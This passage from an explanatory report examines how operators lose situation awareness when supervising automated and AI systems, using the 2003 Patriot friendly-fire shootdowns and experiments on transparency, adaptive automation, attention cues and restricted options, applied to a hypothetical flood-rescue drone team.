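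The computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The screen therefore showed a missile coming straight at the crew, and they fired in self-defence. Their forecast made sense, since a real missile would probably have hit them, but it was based on errors at the two lower levels, perception and comprehension.

The inquiry also found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. To foresee that, they would have needed to know how unstable a classification could be, but their training had not focused on false alarms. It is unclear how long they could have waited. The Ministry of Defence says they had about one minute to decide, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts it at less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different intervals.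 The crew might have had time for a second check in a minute, but hardly in ten seconds.

Commanders wanted a second look before any further shot, so they had units put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Eleven days after the Tornado was lost, the system reported a ballistic missile. US Central Command, which ran the war, found that two batteries and a command centre all detected what they took to be the same missile, and that each unit's report made the others "increasingly confident", according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

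Agreement between two reports is good evidence only if their errors are independent. If each report has a 1 in 10 chance of being false, two independent reports will both be false only 1 time in 100, but if the same fault can produce both, the chance may be close to 1 in 10. *Machine Failing* explains that Patriot radars near each other could create false missile tracks when they followed the same aircraft, so the matching reports may have shared a cause.

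In Hawley's account, the tactical director at the command centre then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director only wanted to prepare, but had either forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode or never known it. As soon as a launcher was ready, the system fired. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile with its own sensor, found the F/A-18 instead and killed its pilot.

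This would be a clear failure to predict what a machine would do next. But Central Command's summary, as The Washington Post reports it, says that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles and that the crews mistook the jet itself for a missile, not that the track was false. If that version is right, the director knew what the order would do, and the error was again at Level 2. Hawley's account is credible because he led the Army's study of the human side of the shootings and had access to the inquiry documents, but he was not a neutral observer, since he had warned the Army about the automatic mode since the early 1990s.

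### Training, trust and workload

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged the Patriot's defence against missiles a substantial success. The Patriot had engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it defended. The Board attributed the attacks on friendly aircraft to poor identification equipment, a lack of shared awareness between air defence systems, and a largely automatic way of operating that suited heavy missile attacks better than this war. It also counted a third incident, in which an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery. The Board cautioned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes.

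False alarms were especially dangerous because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, while the Patriots had to stop nine missiles. If the system mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would show about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of the missiles on the screens would be friendly aircraft. A system can therefore be right about nearly every aircraft and still often be wrong when it recommends firing. In the actual conflict, two of the 11 shots by American Patriot units (18%) hit friendly aircraft.

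There is strong evidence that the crews' automation bias came partly from their Army training. Tests before the war had shown that the Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but Hawley found that the operators' training had not covered this. The Army had taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. The Army's own inquiry criticised the training for relying on rote drills. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), operators had spent 12 years concentrating on ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed for situation awareness had "atrophied".

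Researchers disagree about how much difference better operators would have made. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, while *Machine Failing* doubts that even experienced crews could have done much with so little time and information. That doubt is more convincing for the Tornado than for the F/A-18. In the F/A-18 case, if Hawley's account of the order is right, the director needed only to know that a ready launcher would fire, and more time was not necessary.

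The record contains less about the crews' workload, and none of these accounts includes a measurement of it. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's study, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". That suggests the operators were out of the loop and then had to decide under time pressure, rather than being overloaded for hours.

None of this establishes moral disengagement. The crews believed they were shooting at missiles, so they had no reason to think they were killing anyone, and nothing to excuse. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports Central Command's conclusion that the Tornado's attackers had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. Operators who trust a system without question may feel that its decisions are not theirs, which would be displacement of responsibility, but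 they may also feel fully responsible and believe what it shows them. To establish displacement, an investigator would need evidence that someone in the crew had doubts and a chance to check, but allowed the shot because they considered it the computer's decision.

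## What protects each level, and what it costs

If Hawley's account of the F/A-18 is right, a warning on the tactical director's screen that any ready launcher would fire might have saved the pilot. The warning would have taken a second to read. Most remedies for poor SA take more of the operator's time than that or reduce the operator's control, and a remedy for one failure can cause another.

### Showing the operator what the AI is doing

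Operators who have lost track of the AI itself may need transparency, which shows what the AI is doing now and what it will do next. They may also need explainability, which gives the reasons for its output, mostly afterward. In the van, transparency might be a line on the screen showing drone 2's next building and the data behind the current ranking. An explanation might be a replay the next morning, showing the operator that the AI put the house first because it counted people and left out the water.

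The National Academies committee expects the display and explanations to help at different times. In a fast-moving situation, the operator has to rely on the display. Explanations mostly improve the operator's mental model, which improves SA on later nights. They can affect a decision directly only if the operator has time to read them first.

The arithmetic supports the committee. Checking thirty flags in ten minutes already keeps the operator busy 75% of the time. If each flag came with an explanation that took 5 seconds to read, the operator would be busy 100% of the time and have none left to look at the gauges.

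According to the committee, some researchers doubt that people in demanding military work can spare the attention even for a transparent display. These researchers would instead put the information into training, briefings or reviews after the mission. That works for lasting knowledge, such as how the AI treats wet metal, at least until the AI learns something new, but a briefing can't tell people where drone 2 will go tonight.

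Two frameworks sort information about an AI by the three levels of SA. Jessie Chen and her colleagues published the Situation Awareness-Based Transparency model in 2014. *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI)* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) presents a similar framework for explanations. The examples from the van are invented.

| | Chen's model | SAFE-AI | In the van |
|---|---|---|---|
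| **Level 1** | The AI's current actions, plans and goals | What the AI did or is doing, and what it decided | Drone 2 is leaving the garage for the school |
| **Level 2** | Its reasoning, including the constraints on it | Why it did so, and what this means for its goals | The search plan favours buildings that no drone has visited |
| **Level 3** | Its predictions and their uncertainty | What it will do next or in a similar case, and what would have led to a different result | With a water reading, the AI would have ranked the garage first |

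Chen's model puts goals at Level 1, while SAFE-AI puts them at Level 2 because a goal helps explain an action. Chen's model also starts from the AI's attributes, whereas SAFE-AI starts from what the person needs to know for their task. SAFE-AI's approach seems more likely to reveal the problem at the garage. An AI could display all its plans, reasons and forecasts without anyone noticing that the water level was missing, but analysts who had interviewed operators would know to look for it.

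Sanneman and Shah recommend testing explanations with SAGAT, using questions about the AI's behaviour. This is a stricter test than asking people whether an explanation helped. They also warn that excessive or irrelevant information can confuse people and add to their workload. Experiments are needed to find out how much information is too much, because a framework can't determine that.

### Experiments with more and less information

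The National Academies committee describes an experiment by Mercado and colleagues (2016) that added information in steps. Participants worked with an AI agent and had to use its output when it was right and reject it when it was wrong. At first they saw only the Level 1 information in Chen's model. Adding the agent's reasoning increased correct use by 11% and correct rejection by 12%. Adding information about uncertainty increased correct use by another 2% and correct rejection by another 14%. Participants did not report a higher workload.

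These results are encouraging for the van, where the operator's main problem is a confident but wrong ranking. The committee also cites Selkowitz and colleagues, who found better situation awareness when the display included predictions, and Wickens and colleagues, who reviewed 15 studies and found significant support for transparency as a remedy for being out of the loop.

Other experiments were less favourable. Kunze and colleagues (2019) found that information about uncertainty helped people take over from a machine but increased their workload. In other studies the committee cites, too much information sometimes had a negative effect, which depended partly on the operator's personality. The studies differed widely in what they showed people, so the committee could not tell which kinds of information are most valuable in real time.

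A single confidence figure can express different kinds of uncertainty. Endsley and Jones distinguish uncertainty about the data, about what the data mean and about what will happen next. In the van, a figure of 62% might mean that the camera's picture is poor, that the shape could be either a person or a ventilation outlet, or that the person may have moved by the time the boat arrives. The operator would respond to the first by sending a drone closer, to the second by switching cameras and to the third by sending the boat sooner. Three separate figures would show which kind it is but take longer to read.

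Explanations can also lead people to rely too much on a system. The committee cites studies in which this happened even when the explanations contained no meaningful new information. For example, "House first: highest priority score" looks like a reason but only repeats the ranking. A display like this could encourage automation bias while appearing to reduce it.

### Adaptive automation

An overloaded operator needs fewer tasks rather than more information to read. Adaptive automation estimates how busy the person is, takes over tasks when the workload gets too high, and hands them back when it gets too low. Handing tasks back should keep the person involved in the work.

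Suppose the AI in the van takes over ten of the thirty flags whenever the operator is busy more than 70% of the time. The operator's load falls from 75% to 50%, but they have now never looked at ten of the sites. Glancing at each of these for 3 seconds would raise the load to 55%, a reasonable increase in exchange for knowing that the sites exist.

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested two design choices with 24 US Army aviators. On a desktop simulator, the aviators watched warning lights, answered radio calls, kept a moving circle on target and balanced the fuel in two tanks. Software estimated their workload from the combination of tasks in progress rather than from heart rate or pupil size, because such signals are still too noisy to control automation reliably.

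Each aviator completed four ten-minute sessions. In two, the system took over tasks and returned them without asking. In the other two, it only suggested a change by colouring a switch, and the aviator decided. One session of each kind included a panel showing the estimated workload and the thresholds for a handover. The table gives average SAGAT scores, where 1 is the maximum.

| | System decides, no panel | Aviator decides, no panel | System decides, panel | Aviator decides, panel |
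|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Level 1, perception** | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| **Level 2, comprehension** | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| **Level 3, projection** | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

Aviators who decided on each handover had an average comprehension score of 0.84, compared with 0.64 when the system decided. One comprehension question was which tasks the system had automated during the last round, and people presumably remember switches they pressed themselves more easily. But the aviators who decided for themselves had lower perception scores, at 0.56 compared with 0.64, perhaps because weighing up the suggestions took attention away from the rest of the screen.

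They also spent about 13% of their viewing time on the fuel task while it was automated, compared with 26% when the system decided. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as well-judged trust. It could also be the start of complacency, since the automation was designed to perform at only about 80%.

The panel lowered comprehension from 0.78 to 0.70 but more than doubled projection, from 0.29 to 0.63. Vogl and colleagues nevertheless conclude that hiding the panel improves both, and they recommend hiding it by default in demanding flight. They also conclude, largely from a measure of multitasking efficiency, that the panel increased workload. But in the averages they report, efficiency was higher with the panel, and the aviators rated their workload at about 61 out of 100 with or without it.

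If those averages are right, comprehension is the only good reason in the study to hide the panel, and projection is a good reason to show it. The projection result needs some care, though, because one of the questions was how many seconds remained until the next workload rating, which is not what a pilot most needs to predict.

The safest lesson for the van is that the AI should usually ask before it takes over the operator's work. An operator who agrees to hand over ten flags knows the AI now has them. But each request is another decision, and it comes when the operator has the least time to make one. Vogl and colleagues would therefore allow forced takeovers only in emergencies, with a clear reason on the screen and a quick way for the operator to take the task back.

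### Fewer agents and attention cues

A rescue service can also prevent overload by limiting how many drones one person supervises, but fan-out doesn't measure what that person knows. *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response To Understand Situational Awareness* describes a more direct way to measure this. Pilots controlled increasing numbers of drones and answered queries about where the drones were, and the main measure was how quickly the pilots' gaze responded. This resembles SPAM, with a glance instead of a spoken answer, and it mainly tests perception.

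Limiting the number of drones in the air delays help for people nobody has found yet. If each drone searches eight buildings an hour, grounding one of the four means eight fewer buildings are searched each hour. The operator may make better decisions about the garage while someone waits in a building that no drone has reached.

Attention cues direct the operator to what they have missed, without changing their workload. A system with an eye tracker can compare what has changed with where the operator has looked. In the van, the frame around the garage's gauge might flash when the water has risen 10 centimetres since the operator last looked, which takes half an hour. An operator who checks the gauge every ten minutes would never see the cue, so it would not add to their distractions.

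Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tested an attention calibration system in real flight. An autonomous agent appeared to fly the aircraft through live combat manoeuvres while the pilots monitored it for safety and worked on other combat tasks. With the calibration system, the pilots performed better overall, trusted the autonomy more and had a lower cognitive workload.

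Live manoeuvres make this a more realistic test than most in the field. But Smith and Schnell measured gaze, head position, workload, performance and trust, so the improvement in SA is an inference. Higher trust is not always a benefit. Sanneman and Shah argue that designers should aim for trust that matches what the system can do, because people who trust a poor system more will use it more.

Cues are limited because designers must decide in advance what deserves one. If they never thought of a leaking fuel tank, the system will direct the operator's gaze to the gauges while the tank leaks. Operators may also stop scanning for themselves once they expect a cue for everything important, though Smith and Schnell's results show no sign of this new form of complacency.

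### Showing the consequences

Moral disengagement needs a different remedy, because a disengaged operator may have all the information on the screen and plenty of time to use it. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, tested whether an AI's explanations affect how willing people are to make hard decisions themselves. They recruited 72 people from their university and personal contacts to supervise a simulated firefighting robot, in a task developed with the Rotterdam Fire Brigade.

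The robot made the less sensitive decisions itself and left the more sensitive ones to the person, who could always take a decision back. It estimated moral sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 6, using formulas based on other people's ratings. One of the decisions was whether to send in a firefighter to rescue a badly injured victim. If the temperature was above the safety limit and the victim was far from the source of the fire, the formula was:

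**moral sensitivity = 6.47 − 0.05 × minutes until the building collapses**

With 40 minutes left, the result is 4.47. Each participant worked with two versions of the robot. One left every decision above 3.5 to the person, so it would have handed this one over. The other had a limit of 5.0, so it would have made this decision itself.

The explanations came in three forms. One group got only basic information, including the sensitivity score. The second also saw how much each feature of the situation had contributed to the score, and the third saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option. People in the third group took decisions back more often, especially when the more autonomous robot had kept a highly sensitive decision.

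The type of explanation had only a small effect on what people did, with an association of 0.086 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across all three groups, participants took back just 27% of the decisions that the more autonomous robot had kept but that, by the researchers' standard, a human should have made.

The result fits Bandura's theory, since people will find it harder to disregard a consequence shown on the screen. But foreseeing consequences is also part of projection, so the display may just have helped conscientious people who had not thought that far ahead.

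Verhagen and colleagues collected data that might have distinguished between these explanations. They paused the task to ask SAGAT questions at all three levels, and afterwards asked participants how morally responsible they held themselves and the robot. They then combined the answers with two other measures into a single score for meaningful human control, roughly how well people can knowingly direct an AI and answer for what it does. The type of explanation did not significantly change this score.

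However, the combined score is the lowest of its five parts, so it may not rise when one part improves. If a participant's understanding of the robot scores 0.5 and their sense of responsibility rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the combined score stays at 0.5. The experiment therefore shows that people made different choices, but not that they knew more or felt more responsible.

It also found a failure of teamwork SA. One robot left 71% of the decisions to the participant and the other left 19%, but only 53% of participants noticed a difference between the robots.

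The researchers wrote the consequences before the experiment. In a real flood, the AI would have to predict them, and an AI that ignores the water level would presumably also fail to predict the drowning.

### When safety removes the choice

A rescue service could also block bad decisions. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone that ran into ten critical situations, such as bad weather. Participants had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. Depending on the group, an AI left all six actions available or greyed out all but four, two or one. It always left the right action available in the first nine situations, but in the last, every action led to a crash.

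People with only one available action made correct decisions more often and faster, as expected when only the correct button worked. They also felt less responsible than the other groups, and were less sure that they had caused the crash or had known enough about the situation.

Reducing the number of actions from six to four or two did not significantly change accuracy or felt responsibility. Random guesses would have been right three times as often with two actions as with six, so the AI had probably removed actions that few people would have chosen anyway. Faas and colleagues see some promise here, because designers can apparently remove bad options without making people feel less responsible. But accuracy improved only when people had no real choice left, so the experiment found no setting that made decisions safer and left people feeling just as responsible.

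Participants who were given only one action could still reject it, but did so in only 22 of about 700 decisions. Faas and colleagues call this a pseudo-choice, because rejecting the action could not have solved the problem. An operator whose screen shows "approve" and a greyed-out "change" is in much the same position.

The lower ratings are poor evidence of moral disengagement, because people with one working button actually had less control. Faas and colleagues use an account of responsibility in which a person is responsible for harm only if they contributed to it and understood the situation well enough. An operator who can only approve the AI's ranking barely meets the first condition, and one who can't see the water level doesn't meet the second.

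Making the operator accountable by putting their name on each ranking might counteract displacement of responsibility, but only if they can open the gauges and change the order. If they can't, it just determines in advance who will be blamed. Faas and colleagues warn that overseers can become scapegoats in this way. The danger seems real, since observers in other experiments blamed the human more than the AI even when the AI had given the advice.

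The improvement in safety also depended on an AI that was right all nine times. If the AI in the van is wrong about the garage, it may grey out the only order that would save the person on the roof. Greying out an order might also add to the screen's moral buffer, because the operator would never have to reject that order themselves.

Faas and colleagues ask whether the law should require a human overseer in such cases, when the overseer's choices don't improve the outcome. They don't settle the question, but they suggest that the answer depends on what the overseer is for. If the purpose is to prevent unethical outcomes, the overseer needs knowledge and a meaningful choice. If it is only to improve performance, these matter less, but the organisation still has to make clear what the overseer is and is not responsible for, which would at least be more honest than giving them a control that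 has no effect.

### Using several remedies at once

The operator doesn't have time for every remedy but could use several sparingly. An operator who agrees to let the AI take over ten flags, and glances at each, is busy 55% of the time. Showing the consequences of the three hardest rankings, at 20 seconds each, raises this to 65%, still below the level at which performance seems to suffer. Showing consequences for all thirty flags would take the whole ten minutes. But somebody has to pick out the hard rankings, and an AI that left out the water would probably not count the garage as one.

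| Remedy | Level helped | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Showing the AI's state, reasons and forecasts** | All three in principle | Mixed: people reject more wrong output, but Vogl and colleagues found better projection and worse comprehension | Attention, and in some studies a higher workload |
| **Explaining the AI's reasons afterwards** | Level 2, on later shifts | Mainly the judgment of the National Academies committee | Time for review, and trust that the explanation may not justify |
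| **Adaptive automation with consent** | Level 2 | Higher comprehension among 24 aviators | Lower perception, and a decision at every handover |
| **Fewer agents per operator** | Probably Level 1 | Inferred from research on workload | Less ground searched |
| **Attention cues** | Probably Level 1 | Smith and Schnell found better performance and lower workload in flight, but did not measure SA | Events without a cue may go unnoticed |
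| **Showing the consequences of each option** | Possibly Level 3 | Verhagen and colleagues found that people took back more decisions | More work, and dependence on the AI's forecasts |
| **Restricting the operator's options** | None shown | Faas and colleagues found higher accuracy with a single option, but did not test SA | Less felt responsibility, and no way out when the AI is wrong |
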